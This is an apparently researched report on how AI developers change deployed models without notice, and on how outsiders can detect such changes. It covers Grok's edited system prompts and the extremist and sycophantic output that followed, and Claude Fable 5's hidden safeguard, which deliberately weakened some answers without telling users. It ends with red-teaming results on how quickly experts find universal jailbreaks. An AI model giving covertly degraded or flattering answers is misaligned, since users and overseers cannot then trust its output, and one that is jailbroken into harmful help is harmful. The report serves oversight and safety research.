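OpenAI later made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to a post that a user quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* on OpenAI's forum. This suggests that OpenAI tested at least one routine update for sycophancy, but the post gave no numbers, and OpenAI's model release notes have no entry for the change. Its safety results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant don't include a sycophancy score either. They do cover emotional reliance and mental health, which overlap with the most dangerous effects of sycophancy, but those tests would not detect a model that merely praises bad work.

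OpenAI now publishes safety results for some updates that might once have received only a short note. It added emotional reliance and mental health to its standard pre-release tests, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). In August 2026 it issued a separate card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, which distinguishes the July and August versions of models with the same names. But the addendum for the October 2025 update came out 24 days after the update itself.

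The release notes have improved less. An entry for a June 2025 voice update lists known limitations, including odd sounds resembling advertisements or background music. But the notes for the February, March and May 2026 updates to the Instant chat models describe better tone and style and report no known weaknesses in the new versions' behaviour. None of the entries mentions an opt-in alpha test, although OpenAI had promised these only "in some cases" and may have run some without recording them there.

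Monitoring after launch has caught at least one more mistake. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini, a reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. Catching the problem this way was better than waiting for public complaints, but testing before launch had again failed to stop an apparently minor update.

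It is harder to tell whether behaviour problems now block launches, because OpenAI need not publicize a model it holds back. It has launched models despite worse results on some safety tests. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm, in both fixed and simulated conversations. On the fixed test, the share of acceptable answers fell from 93.6% to 88.4%, according to figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant after finding no increase in undesirable self-harm responses during online experiments.

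OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Instant despite conflicting evidence, as it had done with the GPT-4o update in April 2025. This time it looked for harmful answers instead of relying on users' approval, and it disclosed the conflict. But it had warned when discussing GPT-5.1 that such online measurements have wide margins of error, because harmful answers are rare and the A/B tests are small. Finding no increase in harmful answers was therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.3 Instant was as safe as the model it replaced.

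## What did the changes to Grok's instructions show?

GPT-4o became sycophantic through new training, and OpenAI tested the result before releasing it. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a series of failures that apparently involved no new training. Its chatbot Grok also replies publicly to users who mention it in posts on X, Musk's social network. Changes to Grok's instructions led it to ignore criticism of Musk, bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations and praise Hitler.

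### Three incidents in 2025

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users got it to name Donald Trump as someone who deserved the death penalty. xAI quickly added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). By 23 February, users had found another new instruction: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI never said when it added this instruction, but Grok 3 had been out for about a week at most by then.

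Users found the line because xAI let them read Grok's system prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a former OpenAI employee who he said had made the change without asking anyone, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). xAI removed the line, and Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should", though users had found the problem only after release. The Decoder reported that xAI's review had missed the line before a larger update, which fits poorly with Babuschkin's claim that the employee consulted nobody.

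At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about a baseball player's salary or HBO's name changes. Users noticed the same day, and Aric Toler of the New York Times first documented it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The replies stopped after a few hours, heise reported in *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

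xAI restored the earlier prompt and blamed an "unauthorized modification". Its statement, which VentureBeat reprinted in *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, admitted that someone had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. It did not explain who or how.

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll of six million. The Decoder suggested this was a side effect of the same edit, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. That is possible, but the copy of the prompt came from Grok itself, and the South Africa replies had apparently stopped the day before.

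The July incident was worse. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that supplies the X bot with instructions, and the update accidentally added an obsolete set. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from 16 members of Congress, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (U.S. Senate, 2025).

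By its own account, xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and turned the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. The next day, it said in a statement quoted by CBS News that it had acted "since being made aware of the content". That wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that outsiders alerted xAI. Musk blamed the bot for being "too compliant to user prompts", but some of its Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

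xAI's engineers then removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. They blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. With these lines, Grok echoed extremist threads when it should have refused to join in. xAI deleted the obsolete instructions and tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong.

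The posts caused another problem after the fix. Grok 4, a new model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. It also searched for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought. On 15 July xAI addressed both problems with more prompt edits, and later had to add the words "even when asked" to one of them (Willison, 2025). Prompt edits meant to fix a problem need testing too.

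### Accidents, breaches and intended changes

xAI said the February and May edits lacked approval, but it never called the July code update unauthorized. Engineers may well have reviewed the July update, but they evidently had not tested how Grok would respond in a hostile thread with the added instructions. Anthropic's April 2026 edit to Claude Code is a clearer example of an approved change that had an effect the tests missed.

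xAI also made changes on purpose that other people found objectionable. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, just before the faulty code update, it told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. The New York Times later measured the effect of such edits by running Grok under successive published prompts and asking it 41 political questions written at NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the prompt of 16 May led Grok to decline to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

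*Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (FlowingData, 2025) quotes a passage reporting that by 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Even a deliberate edit therefore had effects that xAI probably did not intend. The business version of Grok, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

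Musk sometimes demanded fast changes to Grok. WBUR (2025) reported that when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became low fertility rates. A company may choose to give its chatbot a political slant, but xAI advertised Grok as politically neutral and truth-seeking, so users who believed this had good reason to object.

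Outsiders can't always tell which kind of failure they are seeing. The February instruction protected xAI's owner, Elon Musk, so it would have looked the same to them whether the edit was unauthorized or managers had wanted it and later disowned it. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved, and there is no evidence that he was, but xAI published no logs that would confirm this.

The cause of the July posts is also partly unclear. The Decoder connects them with the published "politically incorrect" instruction, while xAI blamed the obsolete lines. The instruction and the obsolete lines were both in force on 8 July, and xAI released no figures from its experiments. xAI withdrew the published instruction but restored a similar one on 15 July, so it evidently did not consider that wording dangerous by itself.

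### Why a prompt edit can skip the usual tests

To release new weights, a developer has to train them, load very large files onto many servers and direct traffic to the new version, which gives it several natural points at which to test. Editing a system prompt involves none of these steps. Once an engineer saves the new prompt to the live system, every later request can include it, so the change can reach all users within minutes. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) that a prompt edit can change behaviour quickly without a full update.

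xAI's July statement describes thorough testing for new models. Before connecting one to the X bot, the company evaluates the model alone, then runs tests and red teaming on the whole bot, including its system prompt, with simulated users who resemble those on X. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the statement, also has xAI claiming to evaluate all changes to the bot before release. But the statement gives no details of any test on the code update of 7 July. The fault lay outside the model, where a test triggered only by new weights would not have run.

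Being able to edit a prompt quickly is also useful in an emergency, as when OpenAI made a stopgap edit to GPT-4o's prompt. xAI's risk framework lists system prompts as a safeguard for enforcing its basic refusal policy, so a careless edit could weaken refusals as well as change political answers.

### What would each check have caught?

A review gate blocks a change until someone other than its author approves it. A staged release gives the change to a small share of users first. The table compares both with a regression test of the prompt. The comparison rests on the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the incidents with these checks in place.

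| Change | Review gate | Staged release | Prompt regression test |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Yes, if the reviewer read the line | Probably not, since few users would ask the relevant question | Yes, with a question about who spreads misinformation |
| 14 May: set response about South Africa | Only if nobody could get around it | Yes, unless the editor bypassed this too | Yes, with almost any ordinary question |
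| 7 July: obsolete instructions return | Only if reviewers saw the complete prompt that the code produced | Probably, with fewer people exposed | Only if it ran the complete bot on hostile threads |
| July: "politically incorrect" answers | No, because xAI wanted the change | No, for the same reason | It would measure the shift, but not decide whether it was acceptable |

Even a short regression test could have caught the May edit. If the instruction affected only one reply in ten, 41 ordinary questions would have had about a 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁴¹) of producing at least one affected reply. The July fault depended more on context. A tester might have asked a hundred polite questions and found nothing, because two of the three lines that xAI blamed were instructions to adapt to the surrounding conversation.

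A staged release reduces harm but makes a rare fault harder to see. If only 1% of July's requests had used the new code, a trope that appeared 100 times in an hour might have appeared once, and someone would have had to watch that 1% closely to notice it. The May incident shows that these checks do little if an employee can send a prompt straight to the live system.

### How did xAI's promises hold up?

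After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

The promise of review is the hardest to verify. xAI already had a review process in May, and it has not publicly explained what it added to stop people from circumventing that process. The members of Congress asked xAI to provide this information by 11 August 2025, but it appears not to have published an answer. Its July statement mentions only additional "pre-release processes".

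Reviews can also stop without outsiders knowing. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that reviews of edits to Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, stopped in April 2026 without any announcement. Those were edits to articles, not to Grok's prompt, but a promise to review prompt changes is similarly hard to trust without continuing evidence that the reviews take place.

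The monitoring team, if it existed by then, performed poorly in the July incident. The faulty update went live at 11 p.m., when a round-the-clock team should have been most useful, but xAI says it first noticed the problem the next morning. It then left the bot running until mid-afternoon. In xAI's defence, the worst replies may have come late in the 16 hours, as the company has not said when the first extremist one appeared.

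xAI did begin publishing its prompts, which most of its competitors did not. Of eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic's covered its own apps but not its programming interface, and left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

Publishing Grok's prompts helped journalists and researchers. Journalists could report the "politically incorrect" instruction within days, and the New York Times could test old prompts against new ones. *Don't Change My View* (2025) used Grok 4's published prompt to check that a method for detecting ideological edits also worked on a long, realistic prompt.

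But the public record omitted the instructions that mattered most in July. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the history of xAI's published prompts does not include the line about offending people who are politically correct, which xAI blamed. xAI updated its GitHub repository by hand, and an employee who evades review is unlikely to post the edit there. Willison recommended publishing every new prompt automatically, but this could still miss a fault like July's if the system copied only the main prompt file and not the text that other code added to it.

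Users can ask the chatbot for its prompt, as they did in February, but the answer is not always reliable. Willison first reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok 4, seemed to hide its instructions. He then learned that a display fault might be the cause, or that Heavy might be finding the ordinary model's prompt through a web search.

A copy of xAI's GitHub page from 23 September 2026 shows no update to Grok's prompts since 18 November 2025, although xAI had updated seven of its eight other public repositories in 2026. xAI probably stopped publishing changes to the prompts, because a product with new models is unlikely to have kept the same prompts for ten months.

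This gap includes the controversy over Grok's image editing in early 2026. Grok posted millions of sexualized images on X within days, according to estimates in The New York Times' *Musk's chatbot flooded X* (2026). The repository has no record of any instructions that xAI changed in response.

Even a complete, current prompt would not explain everything Grok does. In April 2025 Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI reportedly had not changed the prompt. When someone asked for openness about other ways of controlling Grok, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The Decoder noted in *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions although its published prompt did not tell it to. It is also hard to predict an instruction's effect by reading it. In July, xAI's engineers had the full text and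 still needed experiments to find which lines were responsible for Grok's behavior.

More recent changes are even harder to explain. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put questions about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. The difference could come from the weights, the prompt or both, and researchers can no longer query Grok 3 to find out.

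## Can outsiders detect an unannounced change?

xAI published Grok's prompts, at least for a while. With most commercial models, outsiders have only the answers from which to work out whether something has changed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made an early attempt to detect such changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, telling both to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

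GPT-4's drop may reflect a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability, and the paper's details support this reading. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite, so it was bound to score about 50%. It had also stopped reasoning step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Without the instruction to reason, the gap between the versions was 9 points instead of 33. The change was a real problem for a customer who relied on that instruction, but the test doesn't show that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics.

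This also wasn't a silent update in the strict sense, because OpenAI offered the March and June models as separate snapshots, which let Chen and colleagues compare them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) nonetheless describes another of the results, a fall from 52% to 10% in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly, as happening "without any version change".

### Telling a change from chance

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that a single version gave a different answer in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases when asked again. A tester therefore has to show that the difference in answers between two dates is larger than this ordinary variation.

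The standard method is a two-sample test. Suppose a tester asks a model 50 times to name a colour, and it picks blue 30 times in March but only 15 times in June. The tester pools the 100 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 50 and records the difference in the number of blues, then repeats this thousands of times. About one split in 200 gives a difference of 15 or more, a p-value of 0.005, so chance is a poor explanation for the change.

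Long answers are harder to compare because two of them are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) solved this in *Model Equality Testing* by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. Their statistic is

D = (average matches within sample 1) + (average matches within sample 2) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

If nothing has changed, answers from different samples match as often as answers from the same sample, and D is close to zero.

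The researchers tried the test on open models they had altered by compressing them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical signature). They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and an average of 10 answers per prompt. The test's median power, its chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It could often detect that Llama-3 8B had received extra training on computer code, even though none of the prompts involved code.

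Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for running one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so chance would account for less than one of these. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Every endpoint from Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and the researchers say they did not share the work with any provider before publishing it.

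Because Meta publishes its weights, the researchers always had an original to compare against. Outsiders can compare a closed model such as Claude only with its own earlier answers, which someone must have collected before the change.

### Cheaper tests

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test cheap enough for continuous monitoring. The researchers sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These carry far more information than the chosen token alone, and in laboratory trials they could reveal a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, disclosed these probabilities.

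*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which the two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model chooses its most probable token. If one token is clearly the most probable, the model chooses it every time, and a small change to the model has no visible effect. If two are nearly tied, rounding and server noise make the choice vary, and a tiny change in the weights can make the model choose the same one every time. The researchers found such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produced different answers. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token wasn't visible.

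Other tests check resellers, which pass requests to a developer's model and could save money by substituting a cheaper one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are consistent. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's choices from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Both tests compare the reseller's answers with those from a trusted service, usually the developer's own, so they would catch a change by the developer only if the tester had kept answers from before it.

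| Test | What the tester needs | Cost | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching characters (Gao and colleagues) | Original weights, or older answers | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year if run hourly | 11 of 31 endpoints flagged |
| First-token probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | An endpoint that discloses probabilities | $0.14 a year if run hourly | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
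| Near-ties (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | A visible first token | $2.20 a year if run hourly | 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |
| Edge-of-knowledge questions (Fang and colleagues) | A trusted endpoint | About $0.67 per audit of GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 28 endpoints flagged |
| Choices from a list (Miao and colleagues) | A trusted endpoint | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | High detection rates in trials on 16 known models |

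The yearly costs are based on the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Frequent testing also creates false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 a year on a model that never changed. The 2025 monitoring project therefore reported a change only when its statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The researchers could rarely confirm the changes they detected. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details of suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Of the eight changes in the 2026 project, one matched a public changelog, in which Together AI recorded redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The 2025 project found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints and one change on 14 xAI endpoints. The OpenAI result is mildly reassuring about the company's weights, but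 a model's reply to the letter "x" contains little information about refusals.

### What a passed test can miss

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cautions that a pass means only that the test found no difference on the prompts it used. Rare behaviour is the most obvious thing a test can miss. If an update makes a model give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, a tester who collects 250 answers has a 22% chance of seeing at least one, and one odd answer would barely change the test statistic.

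A single summary score can also hide a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers in June and August under the same model name. One component of its bias towards yes or no had halved, while a related component had not changed.

Other changes reach only some users. In August 2025, Anthropic misrouted some requests for Claude Sonnet 4. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a tester with access through Google could have run thousands of checks without seeing it. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, but only on Anthropic's own service.

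Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. They began complaining in early August, but the company found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late that month. It had identified the causes by 12 September, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and published a full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. The company promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, where they would be more likely to catch a routing error.

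### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A change that only certain topics trigger is even harder to find with general prompts. Anthropic planned new safeguards of this kind for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. If someone asked for help with frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer. These safeguards "will not be visible to the user", according to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026). For risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, Fable openly handed the user over to a less capable model.

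Anthropic argued that the safeguard would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing models. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). At that rate, 250 requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic would have had a 7% chance of triggering it at least once. Comparing the model's behavior before and after an update would not have revealed it either, because the safeguard was there from launch. The public learned of it because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page system card.

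Users could learn from that disclosure that the policy existed, but not when it was affecting their answers. A researcher who got a poor result could not have known whether the model was weak or the policy had limited its answer. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use strict filters that users could see, but considered the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

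Anthropic reversed its decision the day after launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Fable now visibly redirects such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revised description on 11 June.

Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for evasive users to learn which wordings to avoid, but it also hides the safeguard's mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after its release and getting a visible downgrade from one of the other filters. A later attempt produced a normal answer. A false positive from the hidden safeguard would have looked like a poor answer, and few people would have known to report it.

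### Is a detected change harmful?

The tests measure how different two sets of answers are, which is a weak guide to whether one set is worse. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the measured difference explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between two services' coding accuracy. A repair can also trigger the same alarm as a fault. Anthropic warned that correcting its token-selection code in 2025 might slightly change the model's output, so a sensitive enough test could have flagged both the fault and the fix.

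Some tests are better than others at ignoring harmless adjustments. The test Miao and colleagues describe in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. But it flagged the same model 61% of the time when the tester changed how much the model reasoned. They acknowledge that the test can't determine whether a difference comes from a new model, an added tool or something else in the serving system.

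A tester has to measure harm directly to find out whether a change is harmful. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests. This kind of test is much more relevant to safety than one that detects a shift in a model's favourite colour, but it requires long conversations and someone to judge them.

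It makes sense to run a cheap test constantly and rerun the expensive safety tests when it indicates a change. The safety tests should also run on a schedule, because the cheap test would miss a safeguard like Fable's. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends that business customers run their own regression tests and block any update that fails them. This works only if the developer lets them keep using the old version in the meantime.

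### What developers disclose

Outsiders would have fewer unannounced changes to detect if developers described their updates. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine developers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, safety reports and related practices. One researcher scored the developers and the other checked the evidence. The table gives their findings for six of the nine.

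| Developer | Score out of 37 | Model names | What the safety reports identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | Dated snapshots, and short names that can move | For GPT-5, names such as gpt-5-thinking, without the dated snapshot |
| Anthropic | 20 | Fixed names since the 4.6 generation | For Opus 4.7, the released snapshot, though some danger scores are the highest from several internal versions |
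| Google | 18 | Versioned names, and aliases that follow the latest stable model | Product names; the Gemini 3.1 Pro card compares its safety with Gemini 3 Pro's |
| xAI | 15 | Versioned names | Product names; the Grok 4.1 card corrects an earlier error |
| DeepSeek | 15 | Versioned names, but deepseek-chat covered ten releases in 19 months | No safety figures |
| Meta | 8 | Versioned names | Product names; the Llama 4 card compares its safety with Llama 3.3's |

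Eight of the nine developers keep release notes, but these cover launches and prices better than changes in behaviour. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document how behaviour changed from version to version, and two point out changes relevant to safety. None of the seven developers that run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot is behind it. Chatbot users therefore know less about the version they are getting than businesses that pay for direct access do.

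None of the nine lets an outsider verify that the model answering requests is the one in the safety report. Replicate, a hosting company, already has part of a solution. It labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later check that the contents are identical. A developer could publish a hash without releasing its weights, but outsiders would still need proof that its servers were running those files. Cryptographic proofs could in principle provide this, but Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

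Outside testers also risk breaching a developer's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. Cohere, which came second in the scorecard with 22 points, explicitly prohibits it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid using their services to develop competing products, and a developer might apply that rule to a rival's tests. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or public oversight.

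## How soon are new models jailbroken, and do old jailbreaks last?

Whatever the terms of service say, people start attacking a new model soon after its release, and some of them post the results. Reports of how long a model held out can refer to three different measures:

- days from release to the first public claim of a jailbreak
- days from release to a verified jailbreak, meaning one that someone else has reproduced or independent judges have confirmed
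- hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak

Suppose a developer releases a model on a Monday. On Wednesday someone posts a screenshot of a harmful answer that took them six hours to get, and two weeks later another team reproduces it. The time to jailbreak the model could be given as two days (from release to the first public claim), 16 days (from release to confirmation) or six hours (the time spent on the attack). Six hours is the best measure of the safeguards of the three, because the other two also depend on how many people were trying and how quickly anyone checked.

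### Hours of expert work

The best evidence on how long experts take to jailbreak new models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For each system, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make it comply with most requests for help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

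The 10 minutes and the seven hours measure different work, because the expert used a public technique against the first system but had to invent one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time it took to discover the public technique, and anyone who obtained the seven-hour technique could probably apply it in minutes. The comparison is good evidence that the second system resisted the public attacks the expert knew, and that a skilled person needed most of a working day to develop a replacement. But it is poor evidence of a general trend, because it covers only two systems, which AISI does not name, in one of the most heavily defended subjects.

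AISI also cautions that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or useless to a novice, and expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. Xander Davies, whose team does this testing, called time a "pretty rough metric" in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He said that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. Seven hours by a team with better attacks may therefore indicate more resistance than seven hours would have earlier.

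AISI's times vary almost as much between subjects and developers as they do between the two systems.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, tested on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, both tested on biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

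The gap between subjects within one model is about 30-fold. Developers often build extra safeguards, such as separate classifiers, for a few dangerous subjects and rely on the model's own refusals for the rest. Davies gave this as a reason why a system card can describe strong protection while users quickly post toxic answers from the same model. The system card can still be accurate because those answers came from different kinds of requests.

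AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Making models more intelligent has not solved the problem. In data from a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each developer puts into its defences. Defences for open-weight models have improved less, since users can remove the models' refusals and switch off their classifiers.

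AISI's times aren't comparable with the roughly 3,000 hours that outsiders spent attacking Anthropic's prototype classifiers, because the testers, the target and the definition of success differed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

The most detailed recent results concern GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offered it to a small group of partners in late June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). It was broadly available by 9 July. AISI tested the model's safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its capabilities on public tests of offensive hacking.

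Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected that more red teaming would find similar ones. AISI had broken the safeguards before the general release, so the time to jailbreak, measured from that release, would be negative.

These "hours" aren't directly comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse. The subjects differ, and AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the classifiers' verdicts as they happened and the reasoning of the safety model that reviews flagged conversations. An ordinary attacker would lack this information and would probably need longer. OpenAI's summary also doesn't give exact times or the number of rounds.

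OpenAI's measurements suggest that Sol's protection was weaker for cybersecurity than for biology. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases, although the two sets may differ in difficulty. The model's own refusals had not clearly improved. On the most severe biology requests, Sol avoided an unsafe answer in 94.3% of cases, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and much of that increase probably comes from the layers around the model.

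OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that require hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI added further protections. This result doesn't show how the system would handle other jailbreaks, and AISI found working ones in every round.

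### Days to a public claim

A public claim that Claude Fable 5 had been jailbroken appeared within 48 hours of its release on 9 June 2026, but the claim is disputed, so it doesn't establish that the model was jailbroken in two days. Another jailbreak technique was announced on 24 July 2026 without its details, which makes it harder for attackers to copy but also prevents outsiders from checking that it works.

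Several major releases have better-documented reports. Some come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence that used one AI model to attack others.

| Release | Who reported jailbreaks | Evidence | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | AISI, according to Davies | A number of attacks, reported to OpenAI | Worked with AISI to fix them |
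| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Franco | 620 harmful answers, confirmed by a panel of AI judges | None known |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Four private red-teaming organizations, according to OpenAI | Findings from over a month of testing, which began on 3 June | Says it mitigated all of them before launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June and July 2026 | AISI, according to OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round | Worked to reproduce and block those reported |
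| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Franco | 1,282 harmful answers, confirmed by the same panel | None known |

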